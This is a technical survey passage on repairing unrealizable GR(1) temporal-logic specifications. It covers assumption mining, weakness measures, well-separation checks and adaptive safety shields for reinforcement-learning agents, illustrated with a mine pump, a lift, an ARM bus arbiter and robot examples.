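In the variant that gives methane priority and has the recurring goal GF ¬highwater, the environment wins by never making a helpful move. The algorithm forbids no moves here, because the two players could meet the goal from any state by cooperating. The liveness part of the assumption therefore declares some moves fair, which means that if a run passes infinitely often through a state with a fair move, the environment must make that move infinitely often.

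Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, even for a single recurring goal. Chatterjee and colleagues instead compute a set that stops being sufficient if any move is removed. They start by declaring every environment move fair, then remove moves one at a time as long as the system still wins, much as linear deletion finds an unrealizable core.

Making the environment partly random simplifies the check that each removal requires. In each state with fair moves, a random draw either picks one of those moves or lets the environment choose among its other moves. If a draw is repeated infinitely often, every outcome occurs infinitely often with probability 1. The system wins the original game exactly when it can win the random one with probability 1. For a single recurring goal, each check takes quadratic time.

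The method always terminates and is sound, meaning that any assumption it returns makes the specification realizable. For safety properties and single recurring goals it is also complete, so it finds a sufficient assumption whenever one exists. With more complex goals, the system may lose even when every environment move is fair, and the method then finds no assumption. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) later revisited the question of the weakest assumptions and gave an algorithm for optimal ones that the environment can ensure.

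The resulting assumption is an automaton, which may be hard to read. For an arbiter with requests, grants and cancellations, Chatterjee and colleagues could not express the assumption as a temporal logic formula. Alur, Moarref and Topcu object to this in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* and propose building the assumption from short GR(1) rules that an engineer can check.

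### The refinement loop

Their method handles one counterstrategy at a time:

1. Compute a counterstrategy for the current specification.
2. Find properties that hold in every run of this counterstrategy.
3. Negate each property to obtain a candidate assumption, and discard candidates that contradict the existing assumptions.
4. Add a candidate and check realizability. If the specification is still unrealizable, return to step 1.

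Each candidate assumption rules out the counterstrategy it came from, because the environment can no longer follow that strategy and obey the assumptions. It may not rule out other counterstrategies, so the search forms a tree in which each node is a set of added assumptions and each branch adds one more. Alur and colleagues search this tree breadth-first, trying all single assumptions before any pair.

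For the mine pump without assumption 2, one pass repairs the specification. The environment wins by making high water and methane true together, so every run of the counterstrategy satisfies F(highwater ∧ methane). Negating this formula gives G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane), which is assumption 2.

The methane-priority variant shows how the search branches. In this variant, the environment keeps both inputs true at every step. FG p means that p is true at every step from some point on.

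| Property of every run | Candidate assumption | Specification with this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| F(highwater ∧ methane) | High water and methane never coincide. | Realizable |
| FG(highwater ∧ methane) | Again and again, at least one of them is absent. | Unrealizable |
| F(highwater ∧ methane ∧ X(highwater ∧ methane)) | They never coincide at two consecutive steps. | Unrealizable |

Under either of the last two candidates, the environment can still win by keeping the water high and bringing methane at every second step.

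If the search continues from there, it can produce a bad repair. The water is high throughout the new counterstrategy, so every run satisfies FG highwater, and the search adds the negation, GF ¬highwater, as an assumption. This assumption is the same as the system's goal, so the specification becomes realizable because the environment has to lower the water itself. The loop accepts this repair because it checks only consistency and realizability.

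### Templates and patterns

The methods differ mainly in how they generate candidate assumptions. In *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (Li, Dworkin and Seshia, 2011), the engineer supplies templates, which are temporal formulas with placeholders for variables. According to Alur and colleagues, the method fills the placeholders with every combination of the chosen variables and their negations, looks for a formula that the counterstrategy satisfies, and adds that formula's negation as an assumption.

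For the mine pump, the template "eventually a and b" has four instances over highwater and methane. One of them, F(highwater ∧ methane), leads to assumption 2. The number of instances doubles with each additional variable, although the counterstrategy may satisfy only a few of them. The search is sound because it ends with a realizability check, and it terminates because finitely many templates have finitely many instances. It is incomplete because it cannot find an assumption whose form the engineer did not anticipate.

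Alur and colleagues read the forms off the counterstrategy's graph instead. They look for three patterns:

- **Nodes that every run visits.** The algorithm deletes a set of nodes and tests whether the start can still reach a cycle. If it can't, no infinite run avoids the deleted nodes. The negation is a safety assumption, "never these inputs".
- **Nodes where every run ends up.** Every infinite run eventually stays among the nodes that lie on cycles. The negation is a recurring assumption, "again and again, something other than these inputs".
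- **Steps that every run takes.** The algorithm combines a set of nodes that every run visits with all their successors. The negation is a step rule, "after these inputs, never those".

The engineer only chooses which variables may appear in each pattern. Alur and colleagues prove that the resulting candidates are the weakest possible for their form and the chosen variables if the search does not limit the size of the node sets. Such a limit is usually necessary because the running time grows exponentially with it.

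Selecting fewer variables gives simpler formulas but often stronger assumptions. For the mine pump, an engineer who selects only highwater gets the candidate G ¬highwater instead of assumption 2. The specification is then realizable with a pump that never runs, because under this assumption there is never any water to remove.

The method is sound and stops at a depth the engineer sets. It is not complete, because a repair may need more assumptions than that depth allows or assumptions of a different form.

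Alur and colleagues tested the method on two specifications with a search depth of two. One was the lift specification described earlier, which the environment defeats by never pressing a button. A single counterstrategy gave three candidate assumptions. One contradicted the existing assumptions, and each of the other two repaired the specification. The first of these assumes that somebody presses a button again and again, and the second assumes that a step without a request is always followed by a step with one. Generating the candidates took 0.6% of the computing time.

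The other specification was the ARM bus arbiter without its assumption that the bus is ready again and again. The method recovered this assumption from the first counterstrategy, which had five states and gave five candidates. Finding every repair within the search depth took five counterstrategies, the largest with 25 states. But the experiment allowed only the "ready" signal in recurring assumptions, and the missing assumption was a recurring one about that signal. An engineer who doesn't know what is missing would have to guess the right signal.

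### A request example with a false start

Alur and colleagues use an example from Li, Dworkin and Seshia to show what happens when a candidate misses the cause. The environment controls two signals, request and clear. The system controls two others, grant and valid, and has four guarantees:

- A grant eventually follows each request, at the next step or later.
- After a clear or a grant, there is no grant at the next step.
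- Whenever clear is on, valid is off.
- Again and again, grant and valid are on together.

The specification initially has no environment assumptions, and the environment wins by keeping both of its signals on forever. The `clear` signal keeps the `valid` signal off, so the system never produces a valid grant.

One candidate is GF ¬request, which requires request to be off infinitely often. It excludes the counterstrategy because request was on at every step, but that was not why the system lost. The specification is still unrealizable. In the next counterstrategy, the environment keeps clear on as before and turns request off at every third step.

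The search goes on to find several repairs, including these:

| Added assumptions | Effect |
|---|---|
| G(¬request ∨ ¬clear) and G(request ∨ ¬clear) | Clear is never on. |
| G(request → X ¬clear) and G(¬request → X ¬clear) | Clear is never on after the first step. |
| GF ¬request, G(¬clear ∨ request) and G(¬request → X ¬clear) | Requests pause again and again. During a pause and at the step after it, clear is off. |

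In the first two rows, each assumption looks moderate on its own, but in combination they ban the clear signal either entirely or from the second step on. The last row keeps the initial candidate, which is now useful because every pause in the requests gives the system two consecutive steps without a clear. The system can withhold any grant in the first step and issue a valid one in the second. The environment may still use clear at other times.

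### Interpolants

Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, try to avoid such false starts without asking the engineer for templates or variables. They use the unrealizable core as well as the counterstrategy, so that the candidates concern the signals involved in the conflict. Their method generates candidates in four steps:

1. Pick one run of the counterstrategy at random. A run that defeats a recurring goal ends in a loop, so a finite number of states describes it.
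2. Write two Boolean formulas about these states. Formula A contains the existing assumptions and the values of the signals along the run. Formula B says that the run satisfies the guarantees in the core.
3. Compute an interpolant of the two formulas. A and B contradict each other, because the run violates the core. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, still contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both.
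4. Translate the interpolant back into temporal logic, negate it, and split it into separate candidates.

Excluding a single run is enough to exclude the whole counterstrategy, since a counterstrategy has to obey the assumptions in all of its runs.

Cavezza and Alrajeh illustrate the method with a smaller version of the request example. This version already assumes GF ¬request and keeps only the goal of valid grants and the rule that clear turns valid off. In the counterstrategy, clear is always on while request alternates. The interpolant is "clear is on in both states of the loop". It cannot contain request, which occurs in formula A but not in formula B. One resulting candidate, GF ¬clear, repairs this smaller specification by requiring clear to be off infinitely often.

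A short run may yield too few candidates. For a version of the lift, the first interpolant is only the condition that no button is on at the start. Its negation contradicts the existing assumption that there are no requests at the start. Cavezza and Alrajeh therefore write out the first pass through the loop as separate states and compute a new interpolant. This produces the two assumptions that Alur and colleagues found, and the useless one about the start.

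The translation in step 4 works only if the interpolant is a conjunction of conditions that each concern a single state and do not mix inputs with outputs. An interpolant such as "clear is on in the first state or in the second" cannot be translated, because it joins conditions on two states with "or". When the interpolant does not have the required form, the method returns "false" as its candidate and abandons the branch.

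Cavezza and Alrajeh prove that the search terminates. Every new assumption excludes a counterstrategy that obeys all the earlier ones, so it can't be equivalent to any of them, and there are only finitely many GR(1) assumptions that differ in meaning. With x inputs and v variables in total, a branch can have at most

2^(2^x) + 2^(2^v + 2^x) + 2^(2^v)

assumptions, counting initial conditions, step rules and recurring assumptions in that order. For the mine pump, with two inputs and one output, the limit is 4,368. An alarm as a second output raises it to more than 1.1 million. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of the running time.

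The theorem states that the method ends with a realizable specification, but it does not guarantee a useful repair, because a specification whose assumptions have become "false" also counts as realizable. The method is sound in that each candidate excludes its counterstrategy and a realizability check confirms the result, but it can finish without finding a consistent assumption even if one exists.

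### Dropping assumptions that are no longer needed

All these searches add assumptions along a branch and never remove any, so they can keep assumptions that turn out to be unnecessary. In the full request example with GF ¬request already assumed, interpolation again finds GF ¬clear first. This time it is not enough, because the environment can turn clear on at every second step, and the ban on grants after a clear then covers every step at which valid may be on. The next counterstrategy leads to G(¬valid → X ¬clear), which means that a step without valid is never followed by a clear. Adding this assumption makes the specification realizable, but it would also be realizable without GF ¬clear.

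The algorithm in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, by Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes. After adding an assumption, the algorithm drops any earlier one if the other assumptions together exclude all the counterstrategies that one excludes. In the example, the new assumption also excludes the first counterstrategy, in which clear is always on and valid is always off, so the algorithm drops GF ¬clear.

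Because the algorithm can drop assumptions, its search can reach the same set of assumptions more than once. Skipping every repeated set might cut off the only path to a repair, so the algorithm skips a set only if it has already explored it with the same excluded counterstrategies. Every expansion excludes one more counterstrategy and dropping an assumption never readmits one, so a branch can't loop.

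Searching only minimal sets can also delay a repair, because some good candidates appear only after several others have been added. A hybrid version therefore queues both the reduced and the unreduced set.

Cavezza and colleagues ran a plain breadth-first search, the minimal search and the hybrid for 24 hours each on six unrealizable specifications. The table gives the number of repairs and, in brackets, the most common number of assumptions in a repair.

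| Specification | Plain search | Minimal search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM bus, 2 masters | 84 (4) | 59 (2) | 229 (2) |
| ARM bus, 4 masters | 48 (4) | 24 (3) | 93 (4) |
| ARM bus, 8 masters | 10 (4) | 0 | 3 (4) |
| Colour-sorting robot | 28 (5) | 22 (1) | 59 (6) |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 (3) | 483 (2) | 680 (2) |
| Humanoid robot | 150 (3) | 36 (1) | 164 (2) |

The minimal search found fewer repairs than the plain search, but they were usually shorter. For the colour-sorting robot, all 22 minimal repairs consisted of one assumption, while the plain search found none with fewer than three. The counts overstate the variety of repairs because logically equivalent formulas count as different repairs if they are written differently.

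The searches are slow on large specifications. The bus with eight masters has 55 variables and 157 guarantees, and the plain search tested only 287 sets of assumptions in 24 hours, or about one every five minutes. The minimal search tested 455 sets and found no repair. The hybrid found three repairs. Each of the ten repairs from the plain search either matches one of these three or adds at least one unnecessary assumption to it.

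For each specification, Cavezza and colleagues generated candidates with whichever method had found more repairs in earlier 24-hour runs of the plain search. This was interpolation for the three bus specifications and the colour-sorting robot, and graph patterns for the other two robots.

Cavezza and colleagues' conclusion that shorter repairs are less restrictive holds when the algorithm drops an assumption from a set, but not when it compares unrelated repairs. For the bus with four masters, the minimal search found a repair with a single assumption, G(¬hready → X hready), under which the bus is never busy for two consecutive steps. This repair is much stricter than the equally short assumption that Cavezza and Alrajeh had deleted to make the bus specifications unrealizable, GF hready, under which the bus may stay busy for any finite time.

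### Symbolic repairs

All the searches, from those that use templates to those that look for minimal sets, compute an explicit counterstrategy whenever a candidate fails, which becomes slow when the graph has thousands of states. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) present two algorithms that work on whole sets of states instead of listing each one.

The first algorithm starts from the compact transition system of Kuvent and colleagues. In the methane-priority mine, assuming that the environment repeatedly leaves the group with the invariant "highwater and methane" would exclude the counterstrategy. But the earlier table shows that this assumption is too weak to repair the specification, so a search that tried it would have to continue. The algorithm can suggest many repairs, but it is incomplete, so it may miss a repair that exists.

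The second algorithm infers assumptions directly from the specification, without a counterstrategy. It is complete, so it finds a repair whenever one exists, but it suggests only one repair and offers no alternative if an engineer rejects it.

Both algorithms are sound. On benchmarks from earlier work, Maoz and colleagues report better performance and scalability than previous methods. If the first algorithm finds no repair, the second can still determine whether any added assumption would help. The first may provide alternatives when the second returns an assumption that the real environment does not satisfy.

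### Changing the guarantees as well

Adding assumptions is the wrong repair if the fault lies in a guarantee or an existing assumption. Brizzio and colleagues (2021) say that earlier techniques do not consider this possibility, which they call a significant limitation, and present AuRUS, which can change both assumptions and guarantees. AuRUS uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and combines candidate solutions and keeps the more promising ones. It accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, whereas most of the methods above require GR(1).

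For the mine pump without assumption 2, a repair that only adds assumptions leaves the ban on pumping after methane intact. A method that can also change guarantees could make the specification realizable by weakening this ban, so the engineer has to compare the repaired guarantees with the original ones before building a shield.

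## Judging whether an added assumption is acceptable

A search for missing assumptions stops once the repaired specification is consistent and realizable. Both are properties of the formulas alone, and a repair can have them and still give a useless shield. Before building the shield, an engineer should therefore ask five questions about each added assumption:

1. Is it consistent with the other rules?
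2. Is it true of the real environment?
3. Is it stronger than it needs to be?
4. Can the system make it fail?
5. Can anyone tell during operation that it has failed?

### A repair that lets the mine flood

The methane-priority mine pump lacks assumption 2 and applies guarantee 1 only when the water is high and there is no methane. The environment can defeat the goal GF ¬highwater by keeping both highwater and methane true forever.

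Every run of this counterstrategy reaches a point after which the pump never runs for two steps in a row. A search can negate this property and propose the assumption GF(pump ∧ Y pump), which means that the pump runs for two consecutive steps infinitely often. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* notes that GR(1) assumptions may mention outputs, so this candidate has a valid form.

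The new assumption makes the specification realizable. Two consecutive pumping steps clear the water under assumption 1, so the goal holds whenever the new assumption does. But if methane never leaves, guarantee 2 keeps the pump off and the new assumption fails. The specification then no longer requires the system to meet the goal, so it still holds even though the mine floods.

Georgescu and colleagues instead add the assumption GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which requires two consecutive steps without methane again and again, so the pump has time to clear high water. This assumption also fails if methane never leaves, and the mine floods then too. But an engineer can compare it with gas records from the mine, whereas the other assumption concerns the pump, which the engineer is supposed to control.

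With guarantee 1 in force, both repairs put all 16 states in the winning region, so they give the same shield. The shields differ if the designers drop guarantee 1 and leave drainage to the agent, which can also isolate the pump permanently. Once the pump is isolated, the pump assumption can never hold, so the goal no longer applies and the isolated states count as winning. The shield based on that assumption therefore lets the agent isolate the pump, and the mine can flood even without methane. Under the methane assumption, the environment can keep methane away and the water high, so the goal fails in every isolated state and the shield stops the agent from isolating the pump.

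### Consistency and truth

A solver can check whether the assumptions are satisfiable together, but the check should include the guarantees. Suppose a search proposes the assumption that, infinitely often, the pump runs at the step after methane. This is consistent with assumption 1, but guarantee 2 forbids it, so the new assumption fails in every run that satisfies guarantee 2. The mine specification becomes realizable only because the system never has to meet the goal in those runs.

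Establishing that an assumption is true of the real environment takes measurements or knowledge of the physics, because no synthesis algorithm can do it. In the mine that Georgescu and colleagues simulate, methane appears with probability 1/6 at each clear step and disappears with probability 1/4 at each step with gas. Gas therefore stays for four steps on average and is absent for six. Two methane-free steps in a row keep recurring with probability 1, so their added assumption is true there. Assumption 2 holds in their training environment but can fail in their evaluation environment.

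### No stronger than needed

The simplest way to test an added assumption's strength is to remove it and check realizability again. The assumption that Georgescu and colleagues add is unnecessary while assumption 2 holds. Assumption 2 prevents high water from coinciding with methane, so guarantee 1 keeps the pump on for as long as the water is high, and assumption 1 ensures that the water then stops being high. The added assumption becomes necessary only once the designers drop assumption 2.

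Even then, a weaker assumption is enough. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, call an assumption permissive if every run that satisfies the specification also satisfies the assumption. The two-step methane assumption fails this test, because a dry mine full of gas meets all the guarantees but violates the assumption. The following version passes:

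GF(¬highwater ∨ (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane))

This assumption requires a methane-free period only if the water stays high. The pump can still clear the water, and a monitor would no longer raise an alarm when the mine needs no pumping.

Anand and colleagues intend the assumptions about one component to become requirements on another, so an assumption that is too strong could rule out a workable design. Their algorithm computes permissive assumptions in time proportional to at most the fourth power of the number of game states. The earlier method of Chatterjee and colleagues had to solve an NP-hard problem because it looked for the smallest set of restrictions, which the newer algorithm does not do.

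Engineers usually call one assumption weaker than another if the other implies it, but this leaves many pairs unranked. In the lift specification, "somebody calls from floor 1 again and again" and "somebody calls from floor 2 or 3 again and again" do not imply each other, although the second leaves passengers more choice. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, rank such pairs with two numbers.

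The first number measures how fast the count of allowed finite runs grows with their length. A higher score means a weaker assumption, and 1 means no restriction. For a rule about single states, the score is the logarithm of the number of allowed states, with the total number of states as the base. The mine's three signals give eight states. Assumption 2 allows six of them and scores log₈ 6 ≈ 0.86, while "the water is never high" allows four and scores 0.67.

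Recurring assumptions taken alone all score 1 on this scale because they never exclude a finite run. The second number therefore applies the same measure to the infinite runs that these assumptions exclude, so a lower score means a weaker assumption. Both lift assumptions have a first number of 0.7925. The second number is 0.695 for floor 1 and 0.5975 for floors 2 and 3, so the measure ranks the assumption about floors 2 and 3 as weaker, which matches intuition.

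Applied to the candidates for the mine, each taken alone, the second number is:

| Infinitely often … | Runs excluded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the pump runs for two steps in a row | The pump eventually never runs twice in a row. | 0.90 |
| methane is absent for two steps in a row | Methane eventually is never absent twice in a row. | 0.90 |
| the water is not high, or methane is absent for two steps in a row | As in the row above, with high water throughout. | 0.56 |

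The good and bad repairs get the same score because the measure counts runs and ignores who controls each signal. Including assumption 1 in the calculation changes the first two scores to 0.90 and 0.84. These differ only because assumption 1 restricts the water level after two pumping steps. A weakness score can help choose among assumptions that have passed the other tests, but it cannot replace those tests.

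### What strict semantics still allows

How much the system gains by breaking an assumption depends on how the specification treats failed assumptions. The strict reading of Bloem and colleagues splits the single implication of GR(1) into three:

(θᵉ → θˢ) ∧ (θᵉ → G(H ρᵉ → ρˢ)) ∧ ((θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ))

H means "at every step so far". The middle part requires the system to follow its step rules even if a recurring assumption fails. The last part releases the system from all its recurring goals if a single recurring assumption fails. In the flooded mine, guarantee 2 therefore still prevents explosions, but the system no longer has to drain the water.

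*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* describes a controller that avoided its work by making an assumption fail. The developers had assumed that the station sensor would not change while the forklift stood still, and that driving forward would eventually take the forklift away from a station. The synthesized controller drove forward and, if the forklift was still at the station one step later, stopped forever. The sensor could then never change, so the second assumption failed and the forklift no longer had to do any work.

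### Well-separation

Klein and Pnueli call an environment well-separated if the system cannot force it to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert gave an algorithm for checking this in GR(1) specifications in 2016 and, according to *Spectra*, found that violations are common. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe how the check works:

1. Remove the system's initial conditions and step rules.
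2. Replace its goals with one that is always false, so that the system can win only by making an assumption fail.
3. Compute the winning region as usual.
4. If the region contains a state that the environment can reach while keeping its initial and step assumptions, the specification is not well-separated.

The pump assumption fails the check because the system can leave the pump off. The methane assumption passes because the environment can always keep the gas away for two steps. The tool can also reduce the assumptions to a minimal set that causes the problem, much like an unrealizable core.

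Conner and colleagues show how easily a sensible assumption can be too weak. Their simulated robot delivers items, and any attempt to move may fail. If every attempt fails, the robot can't deliver anything, so they tried assuming that, infinitely often, the robot is either not attempting a move or succeeding at one. But the robot has to log each failure before trying again, and it attempts no move while logging, so the environment could satisfy the assumption and still make every move fail.

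The natural fix was to add a flag that stays on from the first attempt until a move succeeds, and to assume that, infinitely often, either the flag is off or a move succeeds. This made the specification realizable, but it also let the robot violate the assumption itself. If the robot gives up after one failure, the flag stays on forever and no move ever succeeds, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to deliver anything. Conner and colleagues synthesized controllers in 44 trials, using two encodings and 22 variable orderings, and every controller contained states from which delivery was impossible. In one, the robot could end up placing items forever without moving again.

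They also tried adding a goal that made the robot retry unfinished actions. This had no effect on the controller, because when the assumption fails, none of the goals have to be met, including the new one. Removing the assumption and weakening the goal did work. The weaker goal requires that, infinitely often, the robot either finishes its task or has an action fail. The robot must then finish if failures eventually stop, but it doesn't have to if they continue forever.

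A failed well-separation check does not prove that a controller will exploit the weakness. In a river-crossing puzzle with the same kind of flag, the specification failed the check, but the synthesized controllers could always reach the goal. The check can also raise false alarms because it ignores the guarantees. In the delivery task, one assumption was that the robot never carries two items at once. The guarantees forbid the robot to pick up a second item, but the check removed them and reported that the robot could break the assumption. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one, which left the set of allowed runs unchanged. The alarm disappeared in all seven configurations they tested, and the synthesized strategies were the same as before.

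The same effect occurs in the mine. While the limited guarantee 1 is in force, the environment can make the pump run twice by keeping the water high and the methane away for two steps, so a system that follows its rules cannot break the pump assumption on its own. The check still flags the assumption, which is useful because the system could break it if someone removed or weakened guarantee 1.

### Forbidding wins by broken assumptions

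An engineer can change the synthesis algorithm instead of the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues require the system's strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite run, the environment can still satisfy its recurring assumptions.

Their example is a maze of six cells in which a robot must keep visiting two corners. The assumption is that a second robot in the same maze keeps visiting the other two. An ordinary GR(1) tool produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to leave one of the second robot's corners, then parks there forever. In the non-conflicting strategy, the first robot lets the second pass, and both keep visiting their corners.

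Computing such a strategy takes four nested fixpoints instead of three, but the worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. The requirement cannot be written as an extra guarantee, because it concerns what could still happen at each point in a run, not just what does happen. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, likewise synthesize systems that never prevent an assumption from holding, and they add quick tests to detect specifications that would let a system do so.

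These methods help if the environment will satisfy the assumption whenever the system allows it, as a second robot with its own errands would. They do not make the pump assumption acceptable, because the water level need not change in the way that would make it true. Suppose guarantee 1 is removed and the controller pumps only after steps with neither high water nor methane. The strategy is non-conflicting, because a series of such steps would make the pump run twice in a row. But if the water stays high, the pump never starts, and the mine floods even if there is no methane.

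### What a monitor can detect

A single step with high water and methane refutes assumption 2. An assumption that something happens infinitely often is a liveness property, so a monitor can't refute or confirm it from a finite run. Even if methane has been present for a million steps, it may still clear for two steps infinitely often afterwards.

Georgescu and colleagues therefore have their monitor warn the engineers, but not start a repair, if no two-step window without methane occurs for a long time. The right waiting time depends on the gas. With the probabilities in their simulation, the chance that the 30 steps after a step with methane contain no such window is about 1 in 600, and for 50 steps it is about 1 in 50,000. A warning after 50 steps would therefore be good evidence, but not proof, that the gas no longer behaves as modelled.

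Engineers can make the assumption refutable by adding a deadline, for example that every 50 consecutive steps include two methane-free steps in a row. This turns it into a safety property, which a monitor can check with a counter. But the new assumption is also stronger, and in the simulated mine it will eventually fail with probability 1, because the gas is random and will at some point go 50 steps without two methane-free steps in a row.

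A monitor for the pump assumption would be less useful, even as a source of warnings. If the pump has gone 50 steps without running twice in a row, the cause may be persistent gas, a dry mine or the agent's choice not to pump. Only persistent gas is relevant to the assumption the engineer needed to make.

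## Repairing a shield when an assumption fails in operation

An assumption can pass every check before deployment and still be false. If high water and methane coincide in the real shaft, assumption 2 fails, and the specification no longer determines what the shield should do. Engineers can then stop the agent and rewrite the rules by hand, or let software repair the specification during operation.

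*Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) presents a repair method for controllers synthesized from GR(1) specifications. The method weakens the assumptions to allow what has happened, and if the resulting specification is unrealizable, it weakens the guarantees too. On benchmarks from earlier work, it found a realizable specification in almost all cases. Georgescu and colleagues apply this method to shields for learning agents in RepairRL, and they know of no earlier adaptive shield based on GR(1).

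### Detecting a broken assumption

RepairRL translates each environment state into the specification's inputs and each action into its outputs, and a monitor checks the assumptions at every step. To check a step rule, the monitor usually needs only the inputs and outputs of one step and the inputs of the next. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models to repair robot controllers, defines an assumption violation as a triple of these values. For recurring assumptions, the monitor can only issue warnings.

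RepairRL starts a repair at the first violation. The method in *Learning policies for specification updates at runtime* (Benjamin, 2020) instead waits for a user-chosen number or pattern of repeated violations. A repair made after a single anomaly might prove wrong once normal behaviour resumes, and the specification would then flip back and forth. The method also lets users mark assumptions that the repair must not change.

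In the mine, waiting would be dangerous because the two guarantees conflict at the step after high water and methane occur together. But a faulty sensor reading could trigger the same repair, and RepairRL does not restore the old rules afterwards. Designers could combine the two approaches by switching to a safe default action at the first violation and making the repair permanent only if the violation recurs.

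### The repair loop

Two programs take turns. The first is a learner based on inductive logic programming, a technique that finds general rules to fit given examples. The second is a synthesizer, which checks realizability and computes shields. For the mine pump, the repair runs as follows:

1. The monitor records the run up to the step at which high water and methane coincide.
2. The learner looks for weaker assumptions that this run satisfies. The simplest option is to drop assumption 2.
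3. The synthesizer finds that guarantees 1 and 2 are unrealizable under the remaining assumption.
4. The synthesizer returns the counterstrategy already described, in which the environment makes both inputs true.
5. The learner looks for weaker guarantees under which this counterstrategy no longer wins. It replaces guarantee 1 with G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).
6. The synthesizer finds the new specification realizable and computes a new shield.

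If the specification is still unrealizable after step 5, the loop repeats steps 4 and 5 with a new counterstrategy. If step 3 had succeeded, the guarantees would not have changed.

The new guarantee 1 gives methane priority, as in the earlier variant of the mine pump, so every state has at least one legal pump setting.

In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu and colleagues describe three ways to weaken a rule:

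- Add a condition to its "if" part, as in the new guarantee 1.
- Add an alternative to its "then" part. For example, "oxygen falls by one unit" becomes "oxygen falls by one or two units".
- Replace "always" with "again and again" or "eventually".

The choice of repair can determine whether a safety rule is kept. When the arbiter's assumption that it is always active fails, weakening it to "active again and again" keeps the specification realizable with all its guarantees. According to Georgescu and colleagues, the method of Buckworth and colleagues does not consider this kind of weakening. It dropped the assumption entirely, along with the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants nothing. The method also stops at the first repair that works, so it did not look for a better one.

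### Who ranks the guarantees

Step 5 has a second solution for the mine pump. The learner could keep guarantee 1 and change guarantee 2 to G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump), which gives pumping priority over the explosion rule. This specification is also realizable. In the RepairRL paper, Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 instead because they assume pumping after methane is highly dangerous.

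They also describe the repair as autonomous, which is true only if someone has ranked the guarantees beforehand. In their 2026 paper, they discuss the same choice and conclude that an algorithm working only with formulas cannot soundly discard either option, so it should keep both for a stakeholder who knows the domain.

Designers could mark certain guarantees as protected, much as Benjamin's users can protect assumptions. They could also weight each guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues warn that industrial specifications may contain too many guarantees for this, and that stakeholders may not know enough about the repair process to rank them well.

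The repair that their 2026 method produces for the mine pump shows why protection matters. The method searches through many combinations of weakened rules and merges the best into one specification. It prefers the strongest assumptions that admit the observed run, on the grounds that one run is little evidence about the environment and that weakening an assumption too far may cost guarantees later. The pump was off in the observed run, so the repair still rules out the dangerous coincidence while the pump is on. It leaves guarantee 1 unchanged and weakens two other rules:

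- Assumption 2 becomes "high water and methane never coincide while the pump is on".
- Guarantee 2 becomes "after a step with methane, the pump is off at the next step, unless high water and methane coincide at that next step". A further rule requires the pump to go off eventually.

The paper lists the repaired guarantees as equivalent to the originals, but the new guarantee 2 is clearly weaker and also leads to dangerous behaviour. Suppose high water and methane occur together while the pump is off, and both are gone at the next step. Guarantee 1 then requires the pump to be on and guarantee 2 requires it to be off, which is the same deadlock as before.

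The system can avoid this deadlock only by having the pump on when high water and methane coincide. This breaks the new assumption 2, and under the strict reading of GR(1) the system then no longer has to follow its step rules. A shield computed from this specification would therefore force the pump on whenever high water and methane coincide, even if methane was already present in the previous step.

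The repair passes the realizability check because the system can win by making an assumption fail. The well-separation check from the previous section should flag the new assumption, so a repair loop needs both checks.

### The mine pump experiment

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincide, then evaluated them in one where the two can. The agents paid for electricity, whose price switched between 1 and 4. They were also penalized for switching the pump and lost a point for each step with high water.

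The learning agents used a deep Q-network (DQN) and trained for 200,000 steps. The figures are averages over ten random seeds, with 20 evaluation episodes at the end of each run. An episode counts as compliant only if guarantee 2 and the repaired guarantee 1 hold throughout. All rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Training reward | Training compliance | Evaluation reward | Evaluation compliance | Override rate in evaluation |
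|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −850 | 100% | −821 | 0% | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −828 | 100% | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| DQN, no shield | −883 | 0% | −672 | 0% | – |
| DQN, shield with guarantee 1 only | −882 | 0% | −669 | 0% | 1% |
| DQN, shield with guarantee 2 only | −816 | 0% | −814 | 0% | 40% |
| DQN, static shield with both | −807 | 100% | −747 | 0% | 40% |
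| DQN, adaptive shield | −807 | 100% | −765 | 100% | 19% |

The paper's description of the set-up swaps the two single-rule shields. The table labels each one by the rule it kept in every episode.

The static shield with both guarantees fell from full compliance in training to none in evaluation, while the adaptive shield complied in every episode of training and evaluation. The two shields' evaluation rewards differ by 18 points, which is within the statistical noise. The fixed controller with the repaired rules also complied in every episode, but it earned about 250 points less than the adaptive shield.

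The static shield spent 99% of the evaluation in its winning region and always kept the repaired guarantee 1, but it broke guarantee 2 at least once in every episode. This happened because the shield lets through whatever the agent proposes when it reaches a deadlock. If it had kept the pump off in those states, it would have enforced the same rules as the repaired shield.

Georgescu and colleagues did not test a learning agent with a static shield built from the repaired rules in this experiment. The results therefore show that giving methane priority helps, but not whether it helps to discover this priority during operation. An engineer who had anticipated the coincidence could have built an equally good static shield.

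### The Seaquest experiment

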